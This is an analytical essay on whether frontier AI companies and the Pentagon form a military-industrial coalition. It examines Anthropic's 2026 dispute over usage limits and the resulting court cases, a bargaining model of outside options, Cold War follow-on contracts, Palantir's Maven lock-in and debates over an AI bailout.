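The Pentagon has an office that tests weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, just before the department signed its agreements with the four AI companies. Still, the department replaced Anthropic's models within months, so some of its staff can evidently compare products.

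Competition among suppliers helps with that kind of comparison. Google has good reason to point out a weakness in OpenAI's model, much as the Army and Navy disputed the Air Force's missile count in 1960. The Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet missiles and the Air Force expected about 200, but the true figure was 4. Google has less reason to tell the Pentagon that it needs less AI overall.

Officials who get sound advice and officials who have been captured can look alike on any one day, since both listen to a company and then buy something. Over time, though, officials who get sound advice sometimes turn a program down, as Eisenhower did with Nike-Zeus. They can also name someone without a stake who has repeated the important measurements, and they change their minds when a forecast fails. The Hyland panel could correct itself because it had written down how many Soviet tests to expect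 and then counted them. The published contract clauses require AI companies to make forecasts, but they do not show whether anyone at the Pentagon later checks them against what happened.

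## Whether firms and the government depend on each other enough to act together

Lobbying and expert advice can bring an AI firm and a government agency together, but the two will keep working together only while each gets something it could not easily get elsewhere. Cold War contractors had few customers besides the government, whereas frontier AI firms earn most of their money from businesses and private users. In 2026 one of these firms, Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's terms, lost the work and sued.

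### Where the money comes from

Lockheed Martin made about 73% of its 2024 sales to the United States government, according to its annual report. Customers abroad, most of them foreign governments, bought nearly all the rest, and American commercial customers bought about 1%. Lockheed depends too heavily on the Pentagon to sustain a long quarrel with it, and the Pentagon can't easily replace Lockheed because no one else makes the F-35 fighter.

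Large technology companies are in a very different position. *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report by the economist Cecilia Rikap for the British think tank Common Wealth, lists the companies' Pentagon contracts alongside their revenue. The table adds Lockheed for comparison.

| Company | Government business | Yearly revenue | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed Martin | About $52 billion in sales to the US government | $71 billion | 73% |
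| Microsoft | $1.5 billion in active Pentagon contracts | $282 billion | 0.5% |
| Amazon | $573 million in active Pentagon contracts | $638 billion | 0.09% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $18 million in active Pentagon contracts | $350 billion | 0.005% |

The totals for the technology companies cover contracts active in fiscal year 2025. Some of these contracts run for several years, so the payments in any one year were probably smaller, but the totals also leave out secret contracts. Tech Inquiry's much larger figure for Microsoft, $13.5 billion from 2018 to 2022, is still less than 2% of the company's revenue in that period.

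Federal contracts with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, civilian and military together, grew about thirteenfold from 2008 to 2024, but were still small compared with the companies' revenue in 2024. Palantir, the maker of Maven, is closer to the older pattern of dependence on government, since governments supplied more than half of its revenue that year.

Anthropic resembles the technology giants in this respect. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by midyear, according to Particle News. At up to $100 million a year, the agreement was worth at most 0.7% of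 annualized revenue in February and 0.2% a few months later.

But direct sales understate how much the government can hurt such a company. Anthropic told the court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was asking the court for protection, but the gap between $100 million and several billion is plausible because many private customers also work for the government. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put sales to businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and businesses buy in large amounts and have lawyers who check government blacklists.

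### What else the firms want

Rikap argues that the largest companies take military contracts, which bring them little money, because they want political support. Google even gave the government a temporary 71% discount on some of its services. A company whose technology the government relies on can ask for lighter regulation at home and protection from regulators abroad. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies, and in June 2026 he threatened the European Union with 100% tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax.

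The companies also make concessions. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers to settle claims that it had tricked people into subscribing to Prime. Nvidia has to give the government 25% of what it earns from selling certain chips in China. Rikap calls the companies and the government "frenemies", members of a ruling coalition who sometimes strengthen each other and sometimes take power from each other.

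Some economists argue that the more a government and a company depend on each other, the less likely the government is to regulate the company in ways that seriously threaten its economic power. An official whose department runs on the company's cloud, for example, will hesitate to break up the company, tax it heavily or restrict the data it collects.

This is plausible, but recent history does not fit a strong version of it. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Google and Amazon places on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Within a year, the Justice Department had brought an antitrust case against Google and the Federal Trade Commission had brought one against Amazon. The officials who sued the companies worked in different agencies from those who depended on them. Rikap would reply that such cases have ended in remedies the companies can tolerate. That may be true, but judges with no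 role in buying the Pentagon's cloud services decided some of those remedies.

Rikap expects the companies to become the stronger party. They sell cloud services as closed products, so the armed forces use them without learning how they work, and each year of use makes it harder to switch providers. The companies are also building data centers around the world, which makes them less reliant on Washington. Her argument is more persuasive for cloud services, where moving years of data and software is slow and expensive, than for AI models, which a customer can sometimes replace in months.

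Her "frenemy" label is also hard to test, because it fits almost anything the two sides do, whether they cooperate or fight. She does say that the coalition would end if one side became strong enough that it no longer had to make concessions to the other.

### A bargaining example

Economists use the term outside option for what a party would have if it walked away from a deal. The better a party's outside option is, the more it can demand. In an invented example, a firm and a state can produce something worth 100 by working together. Each gets at least its outside option, and they share equally whatever is left over, which is called the surplus. (The mathematician John Nash proposed a general form of this rule in 1950.)

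Without a deal, a traditional contractor would get only 10, because few others want what it makes. The state would get 30, since it could build something worse by itself. A deal worth 100 therefore creates a surplus of 60 over the 40 they would have separately. They split the surplus equally, so the contractor ends up with 10 + 30 = 40.

An AI firm with many private customers has an outside option of 60. The surplus is now 10, and the firm gets 60 + 5 = 65. If the state can threaten a blacklisting that would scare off private customers and cut the firm's outside option to 20, the surplus becomes 50 and the firm gets 20 + 25 = 45.

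| Firm | Firm's outside option | State's outside option | Surplus | Firm gets | State gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional contractor | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| AI firm | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| AI firm threatened with blacklisting | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |

The AI firm gets a larger share than the contractor but has less reason to care about the deal, because it would lose 5 by walking away and the contractor would lose 30. Private income therefore strengthens a firm's bargaining position but weakens its coalition with the government.

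A believable threat of blacklisting raises the state's share from 35 to 55 and multiplies the surplus by five. The firm now needs the state, but only because the state can take away its other customers. In this example the state creates the dependence itself, whereas theories of the military-industrial complex usually assume that the two sides come together because their interests already coincide.

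The state's threat to blacklist the firm has limits. If the firm refuses anyway, the state has to carry out the blacklisting and gets only its outside option of 30, less than the 35 it could have had without any threat. A court might also block the blacklisting. If a rival firm offers nearly as good a product, the state's outside option might rise to 45. The state and the AI firm would then do better apart, because their outside options would total 105 (45 plus the firm's 60), more than the 100 they could produce together.

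Google withdrew from the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018, after employees found out that the company had been secretly working on it and thousands protested. The project then used AI to analyze drone footage. Leaving barely affected Google's search and advertising business, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. Google was also free to return, and by 2025, as Rikap notes, it was openly promoting its military contracts.

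The arithmetic leaves out non-financial motives. Changing the split won't sway a company that refuses to allow a particular use on any terms, or an official who thinks that no supplier may set conditions for the armed forces. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved both motives.

### The two refused uses

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". But Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

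In the fall of 2025, while discussing a place for Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. He also argued that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do, so allowing all lawful uses might permit too much.

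The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a supplier, decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A military planner would understandably refuse that condition. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business. But if it supplies something critical and keeps control over lawful uses, he argued, the armed forces can't make plans that depend on it.

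Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept.

He threatened to have the department designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created mainly to address sabotage by foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which the law firm Willkie (2026) said could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's own terms. Although the first threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that it was too important to lose, both make sense as ways to leave the company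 worse off if it didn't reach a deal.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The agreements with eight companies for classified networks followed in May.

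OpenAI may not have given the Pentagon everything Anthropic had refused, since OpenAI says its agreement has similar limits. Amodei dismissed these limits as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press obtained.

### A threat to customers and suppliers

Hegseth went much further than canceling a contract when he said that no company doing business with the American military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, that included Amazon and Google, which supply the Pentagon and have also agreed to supply Anthropic with enormous amounts of computing power. Unlike the Pentagon's business, chips and data centers are essential to a frontier AI firm's survival. If the government had been able to enforce this order, it could have pushed Anthropic's outside option well below 20.

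More than a hundred worried business customers soon contacted Anthropic about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

The government then retreated in court. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the government's lawyers agreed contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude on unrelated projects. They even accepted that a contractor could use Claude as a general tool for writing software that would end up in a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26, less than a month after the announcement.

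Anthropic's revenue more than tripled during the months of the dispute. The company may still have been hurt, because demand for AI was growing fast and it might have earned even more without the blacklisting. But Anthropic clearly kept most of its ability to sell to customers other than the government, which its lawyers had gone to court to protect.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had let its alternatives to Anthropic get worse. Until shortly before the break, Anthropic had the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The "many other vendors" Hegseth mentioned did not yet have models running on most of the systems that mattered.

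The government could not do without Claude immediately, which explains why the ban included a transition period. Hegseth declared Anthropic a danger to national security and, in the same announcement, required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time.

The Pentagon could do without Claude fairly soon, however. The replacement in Maven took only months, and Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and was unlikely to call the replacement a mistake, so his account needs support from the people who use the systems. Still, the Pentagon could not have changed suppliers that quickly in an ordinary weapons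 program; replacing the F-35, for example, would take more than six years.

Officials also kept talking to Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had just labeled the company a risk.

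### Two laws and two courts

The government had invoked two laws on supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model through a back door after delivery. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust the company, and the supporting memorandum connected this distrust to Anthropic's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and that it had not given the company a chance to respond first. She added that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from whomever it liked.

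The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the government. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a covered risk in its own or its contractors' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

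The reasoning may matter more than the result. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could together justify the decision. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are also black boxes. If an opaque product and an official's distrust are enough, the Pentagon can exclude any frontier AI firm that displeases it.

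*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as had employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. At the same time, some of the industry's largest companies were taking over Anthropic's work.

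Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second one, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed Lin's March order, but the two sides put that appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

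If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can stop buying from a firm that refuses its terms and keep the firm's models out of its contractors' work on Pentagon systems. But it can't order every other agency and every private business with a military contract to stop dealing with the firm in retaliation for criticism. An AI firm that refused would then lose its military business and some worried customers. Most frontier AI firms could bear that loss, at least while private demand is strong.

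Even a company that wins every purchasing case can have reason to keep officials happy, because the government has other ways to put pressure on it. The export controls that held up Anthropic's newest models in June affected ordinary commercial sales and were unrelated to Pentagon contracts. Fortune (2026) quoted David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, who expected the company and the administration to settle their dispute within 48 hours and have another like it six weeks later. The article also suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue.

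### Three readings of the dispute

The dispute supports at least three accounts of who has power over whom. It is therefore weaker evidence against the thesis than it first appears, even though members of a coalition should not spend most of a year in court against each other.

One reading is that the state commands the firms. A president's social media post was enough to make agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drop Claude within days. The Pentagon replaced its main AI supplier in about half a year, and rivals accepted its business immediately. If this reading is right, the thesis is wrong about the danger, and AI firms are closer to the subordinate weapons makers that Melman described.

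Another reading is that the firms can refuse the government. Anthropic kept both of its limits, multiplied its revenue and won in one of the two courts, and within weeks officials wanted its newest model. No traditional contractor could have done this. On this reading, the second claim of the thesis is false for now, because the firms and the government don't need each other enough to act together.

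The third is that the quarrel was about how a coalition divides its gains, in this case who sets the terms of use. Business partners often sue each other and later sign new contracts. Anthropic never objected to supplying the military. It had accepted intelligence analysis and offensive hacking as uses, it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it later donated to the Genesis Mission. Michael thought a deal was close even after the designation.

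The third reading explains the continued negotiations better than the other two, but it doesn't fit well with what the dispute was about. A dispute over gains normally ends when one side offers the other more. Anthropic did not ask for more money. It gave up its Pentagon agreement, and risked far more, for limits that would mainly protect Americans from surveillance and people in war zones from unreliable weapons. Cynics can answer that a reputation for principle is valuable to a company whose customers need to trust it. Even so, the limits served people outside the supposed coalition, and a coalition run for its members' common benefit would have given up those limits in a deal.

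The first two readings can be reconciled. When several firms have models of similar quality, the Pentagon can discipline any one of them by turning to another. If the firms acted together, they could probably refuse the government, which can't build a frontier model by itself and would have almost no alternative. In February 2026 they did not act together, and the Pentagon had a replacement the same day.

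The government is hard for AI firms to capture if it can switch suppliers. But competition among the firms is less reassuring for democratic control, because it made it easier for the executive branch to get AI without the limits that one firm had wanted, or at least without that firm's wording of them. Congress had not decided whether those limits should apply.

### What would tell them apart

Evidence that might distinguish the readings could appear within a year or two.

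| Evidence | If the state commands | If firms can refuse | If a coalition is dividing its gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text of the rivals' agreements | No real limits on lawful use | Real limits, which the Pentagon accepted | Limits with vague wording that lets both sides claim success |
| The next firm to dislike a Pentagon demand | Gives in quietly | Refuses and keeps its other customers | Trades the point for something else it wants |
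| Anthropic's return to Pentagon work | On the Pentagon's terms | With its two limits, or not at all | Soon after the lawsuits end, on terms neither side publishes |
| Firms' lobbying on military AI | Supports whatever officials ask for | Often opposes officials | Joins officials in asking for larger budgets and less outside scrutiny |

The second row will be hard to observe because a firm that gives in quietly leaves no record. The public will mostly hear about refusals, so anyone who counts only the disputes in the news will think firms resist more often than they do. The agreements would be better evidence, which is a reason for Congress to insist on seeing them.

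The last row matters most for the thesis. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the armed forces may do with AI, but they have not publicly fought over how much of it the government should buy. Lockheed and the Air Force also argue bitterly about prices and delays, but then defend the same aircraft before Congress.

The answer could also change as each side's outside options change. If private investors lost enthusiasm, as the fall in AI shares in late 2026 suggested they might, a frontier AI firm would value a government contract much more than Anthropic did in February. If one firm pulled far ahead of the others, the Pentagon would lose its ability to switch suppliers. A joint venture of the leading laboratories would have both effects if it also limited whom they could sell to. In the bargaining example, a firm with an outside option of 10 and a state with an outside option of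 5 would have a surplus of 85, more than the traditional contractor's 60. Both would then lose too much by leaving over a disagreement about surveillance.

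## Whether the coalition would outlast the threat that created it

If the United States began a joint AI effort to stay ahead of China, the reason for it would weaken once China had clearly fallen behind or the two governments had agreed to slow down. The thesis predicts that the effort would continue anyway, because the people in it would by then have budgets, jobs and investments to protect. The best evidence on this prediction comes from weapons makers, who went through long declines in military spending after Vietnam and after the Cold War.

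### The follow-on imperative

A follow-on contract gives a supplier a new order as its old one ends, which keeps its production line open. The political scientist James Kurth argued that the Pentagon was under heavy pressure to award such contracts whether or not it needed the weapons. He called this the "follow-on imperative" and explained it in testimony to Congress in September 1977, printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977).

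Kurth followed nine production lines at seven aerospace companies from 1960 to 1977. When a line was finishing one major contract, it usually started another within about a year, usually for a more advanced version of the old weapon. The table gives some of his examples, with his dates.

| Production line | Old contract ends | Next contract enters production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vought | F-8 fighter, 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft, 1966 |
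| Boeing | Minuteman missile, 1968 | Minuteman III, 1968 |
| Lockheed (missiles) | Polaris missile, 1968 | Poseidon, 1968 |
| McDonnell | F-4 fighter, 1972 | F-15, 1973 |
| General Dynamics | F-111 fighter-bomber, 1974 | F-16, 1977 (in development from 1974) |

By Kurth's count, 15 of 17 major contracts fit the pattern. Chance is a poor explanation, because if each production line finishes a big contract every eight or nine years, a new contract awarded at random would arrive within a year of one ending only about a quarter of the time. But Kurth counted generously. He included the B-1 bomber as a "delayed" successor to the B-70 despite a six-year gap, and he counted upgrades within one family of missiles as separate contracts.

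Experience could also explain the pattern, since a company that has just built a missile is probably a good choice to build the next one. Kurth answered with three cases in which higher officials overruled technical evaluators who had chosen a different company. The evaluators preferred Boeing for the F-111, which went to General Dynamics, and for the C-5A transport, which went to Lockheed. They preferred Martin for the Apollo spacecraft, which went to North American. In other cases the government had kept the evaluators' advice secret, so outsiders could not tell how often officials overruled it.

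Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official, offered a less sinister explanation at the same hearing. He said a company running out of work puts its best engineers on the next bid and offers a very low price, so it often wins without any favors. As a counterexample, he noted that the Pentagon had just turned down Vertol, a helicopter maker that badly needed the business, because a rival already had an order for more than 1,000 similar helicopters and could add 300 more cheaply.

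Kurth also used his theory to make predictions. In 1977 four production lines were about to run out of work. He expected Boeing to get either the MX missile or a cruise missile, and strong pressure to find new work for Vought and for Lockheed's plant in Georgia. Boeing did win the air-launched cruise missile, and Lockheed's Georgia plant got an order for 50 more C-5s. Rockwell did better than Kurth expected, because President Reagan revived the B-1 after President Carter had canceled it. Only Vought never built another major military aircraft of its own. This is a good record, but defense spending grew by 40% from 1980 to 1985, and almost any contractor can expect a new order in such years.

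### Why officials find it hard to stop

Officials who keep a production line open may have good reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* argues that skilled workers who leave defense manufacturing are hard to recruit back and cost more when they return. After the Second World War, the United States abandoned its ammunition plants, then had to pay to reopen them for the Korean War. By 1965 the Army had kept 26 of 40 plants and was running only eight, and it faced shortages again in Vietnam, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025).

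An idle production line can be a kind of insurance. But people can make this argument for any line in any year, and the people who know the most about a line's value usually work on it.

Money already spent adds to the pressure to continue a program. Suppose a weapon has cost $8 billion and needs another $4 billion, while a different weapon could do the same job for a total of $3 billion. The government should switch, because the $8 billion is gone either way. But officials have to explain the $8 billion to Congress only if they switch. Local jobs, which help programs win votes, make the explanation harder. The senator who chaired Kurth's hearing said that canceling the B-1 put 9,000 people out of work overnight.

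These pressures don't always keep a program going. As Kurth acknowledged, the government gave up on both the B-1 and a missile defense system after spending billions on them, though it later revived the B-1.

### What survived the cuts

Adjusted for inflation, the defense budget fell by roughly a third between 1968 and the mid-1970s, and by roughly a third again between 1985 and the late 1990s. The second decline included a drop of 17% under President George H. W. Bush and a cut of almost 8% in fiscal year 1994, according to Mullins. The Pentagon and its contractors objected to both declines, as Hot Air's *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) points out, but Congress made the cuts anyway, so the alliance cannot have had full control of policy.

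But spending never returned to what it had been before the Korean War. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the budget was still about two-thirds of its 1985 level. Gholz and Sapolsky argued in *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* that the decline was less extreme than many people believed. They blamed the remaining surplus factories on Congress's "pork barrel instincts" rather than on any threat. Some of the money had other purposes, such as deterring Iraq and North Korea. It is hard to say how much of the budget survived because of those purposes and how much because its beneficiaries defended it.

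Individual firms had less protection. Curtiss-Wright, which made airplanes, engines and propellers, was once the second-largest manufacturer in the United States, but its wealth and connections did not keep it prosperous in the Cold War. It was slow to move from piston engines to jets, lost a fighter competition in the late 1940s, and sold its airplane business. *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation and Cold War-Era Defense Procurement* (Gholz, 2000) uses the histories of the company's three divisions to test four explanations of what the Pentagon bought. The theory of the military-industrial complex explained those purchases less well than the view that the armed services bought what suited their own strategies and organizations.

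The case shows that a giant contractor can fail, but it covers only one company, which declined before the permanent arms industry had fully formed. Gholz began from the fact that other leading aerospace suppliers stayed near the top year after year.

The United States had 107 major defense firms when the Cold War ended and five by the end of the 1990s, according to a former Senate staff director quoted by Hot Air. The consolidation is usually traced to a 1993 dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper. William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary, told executives that the budget could no longer support all their companies and encouraged them to merge. The Pentagon later reimbursed some of their restructuring costs.

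Mullins thinks the dinner gets too much blame for the defense mergers. A Pentagon official had already told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. One study that Mullins cites estimated that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, mostly while military spending was rising. Another found that defense mergers followed mergers in the rest of the economy more closely than they followed the defense budget. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid antitrust challenges.

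That seems right about the cause, but a merger is weak evidence that Kurth's pattern ended. General Dynamics built the B-58, the F-111 and the F-16 at a plant in Fort Worth, Texas. The company sold the business to Lockheed in 1993, and the same plant now builds the F-35, so the pattern continued under a new owner.

Weapons programs were the hardest thing to cut. When budgets fell, the Reagan administration stretched programs out instead of canceling any. This usually raises the cost of each weapon, because the factory's fixed costs are spread over fewer units a year. Under George H. W. Bush, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to eliminate several programs, but Congress stopped him. He did cancel the Navy's A-12 attack plane in 1991, and the government and the contractors fought in court over the bill until 2014. The Clinton administration stretched schedules again and revived programs that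 Cheney had wanted to end.

Dunlap (2011), in *The Military-Industrial Complex*, concluded that the complex as a whole was in decline, even though military spending was near its highest level since the Second World War. Both could be true, because firms and programs can decline while total spending stays high.

| What might persist | Record after Vietnam and the Cold War | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
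| Total spending | Fell by about a third each time, but stayed far above its level before Korea | Partial |
| Particular firms | Some giants faded, and most major firms merged or left | Weakest |
| Particular programs | Congress and three administrations mostly stretched or revived them | Strongest |

Even programs end eventually. The Mitchell Institute's *The Vanishing Arsenal of Airpower* predicted that the United States would have only one production line for its most advanced fighters by 2012, and that the C-17 transport factory would close soon afterward, as it did. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the thesis, that a program can run for years after its justification has weakened, even while the total budget shrinks and its maker changes owners.

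### What would keep an AI program going

AI models lack the feature that mattered most to Kurth, a production line that has to be kept open. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and a newer one overtakes it within months. The skilled teams also have plenty of private customers, so the Pentagon does not need to buy unwanted models to keep OpenAI's researchers together.

That would change if a joint AI effort moved researchers to a secure site and took them off commercial products. Officials would then have a small team with rare skills and security clearances but no other work. Each model would also have an obvious successor, since a larger one could always be built.

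Data centers last longer than models. Owners replace the chips every few years, but the buildings and power lines can last for decades. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to build data centers that the government would own and contractors would run. James Mazol, a senior research official, said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

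Government ownership would make it easier to replace the contractor running a site, but perhaps not easier to close the site. In 1977 the government still owned 89 defense plants and was negotiating to retire only seven. Gansler told the committee that the Pentagon wanted to sell its plants and that Congress was the main obstacle.

### Palantir's hold on Maven

The Maven Smart System is the clearest example of how an AI program can become hard to give up. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The software now combines many kinds of intelligence on one map, suggests which weapon could strike a target, and lets an officer order the strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

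*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) explains that taxpayers paid to develop Maven, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the armed forces. It argues that renting leaves the military with little control over software that guides life-and-death decisions. Palantir can reply that Maven runs on its commercial platform, which other customers also use. Ownership still matters, because another company can't simply take over the software when the license ends.

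The number of Maven users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, during the war with Iran. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it its own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. An analyst at the Project On Government Oversight called this "as permanent a position as a program can get", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

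The spending limit on Palantir's contract has grown from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. If those systems are gone, the military has fewer alternatives to Maven.

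A system becomes harder to leave as it grows. In an invented example, a rival platform would save the Pentagon $60 million a year, but moving to it would cost $1 million for each of 180 data sources and $3,000 in training time for each user. (A single command, the one responsible for the Middle East, connected 179 sources to Maven in 2024.)

| Users | Reconnecting data | Training | Total cost of leaving | Years to recover it |
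| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | $180 million | $60 million | $240 million | 4 |
| 100,000 | $180 million | $300 million | $480 million | 8 |

A careful official would switch in the first case and might well stay in the second, even though the rival is equally good in both. This can happen without any lobbying. Palantir could also raise its price somewhat without losing the customer.

CSIS notes that Palantir describes its software as able to run different companies' models, so the AI models inside Maven should be easier to change than the platform. Replacing Claude has still been hard. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was making Palantir's platform more permanent.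 If changing models becomes routine, the military could end up depending on companies such as Palantir, which connect models to military data and users, while the frontier AI firms become replaceable. The thesis usually assumes that the frontier firms would be the permanent members of the coalition.

Maven may also be growing because it works. User growth alone can't show whether the military finds the product useful or is locked into it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that becoming a program of record would push the armed services to organize training and maintenance, but she worried that it might also stifle the innovation that had made Maven popular.

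Maven's original purpose remains, because drones still record too much video, but the program has also acquired new ones. Officials now want to use it to manage supplies for wars lasting six months. If the rivalry with China eased, Maven's supporters could still justify the program by pointing to its several other missions.

### If investors pull back

Frontier AI firms have not needed a program like Maven mainly because they have had private money. That money looked less certain in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

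A falling share price makes it harder for a company to raise new cash, and frontier AI firms need a great deal of it. OpenAI's 2025 fundraising plan of up to $40 billion was 200 times the maximum value of its first Pentagon agreement. Ordinary contracts could not replace investors on that scale, so the government would have to offer loans, guarantees or a very large national project.

The government has rescued a military contractor before. In the early 1970s Lockheed nearly went bankrupt over a commercial project, the L-1011 airliner. Congress guaranteed Lockheed's bank loans in 1971, after the Senate approved the measure by a single vote, so the public shared the risk. *The Jetmakers*, a book about the jet aircraft industry, cites the crisis as evidence that the government "shrinks from the economic dislocations of a large bankruptcy".

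Several groups want Congress to rule out a bailout of the AI industry. On November 20 the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to reject public money for the industry in advance and under any circumstances. Two of the group's staff, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), had already argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that voters in a crisis need to see officials putting them ahead of people who are already rich. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, also calls on policymakers to prepare to refuse a bailout.

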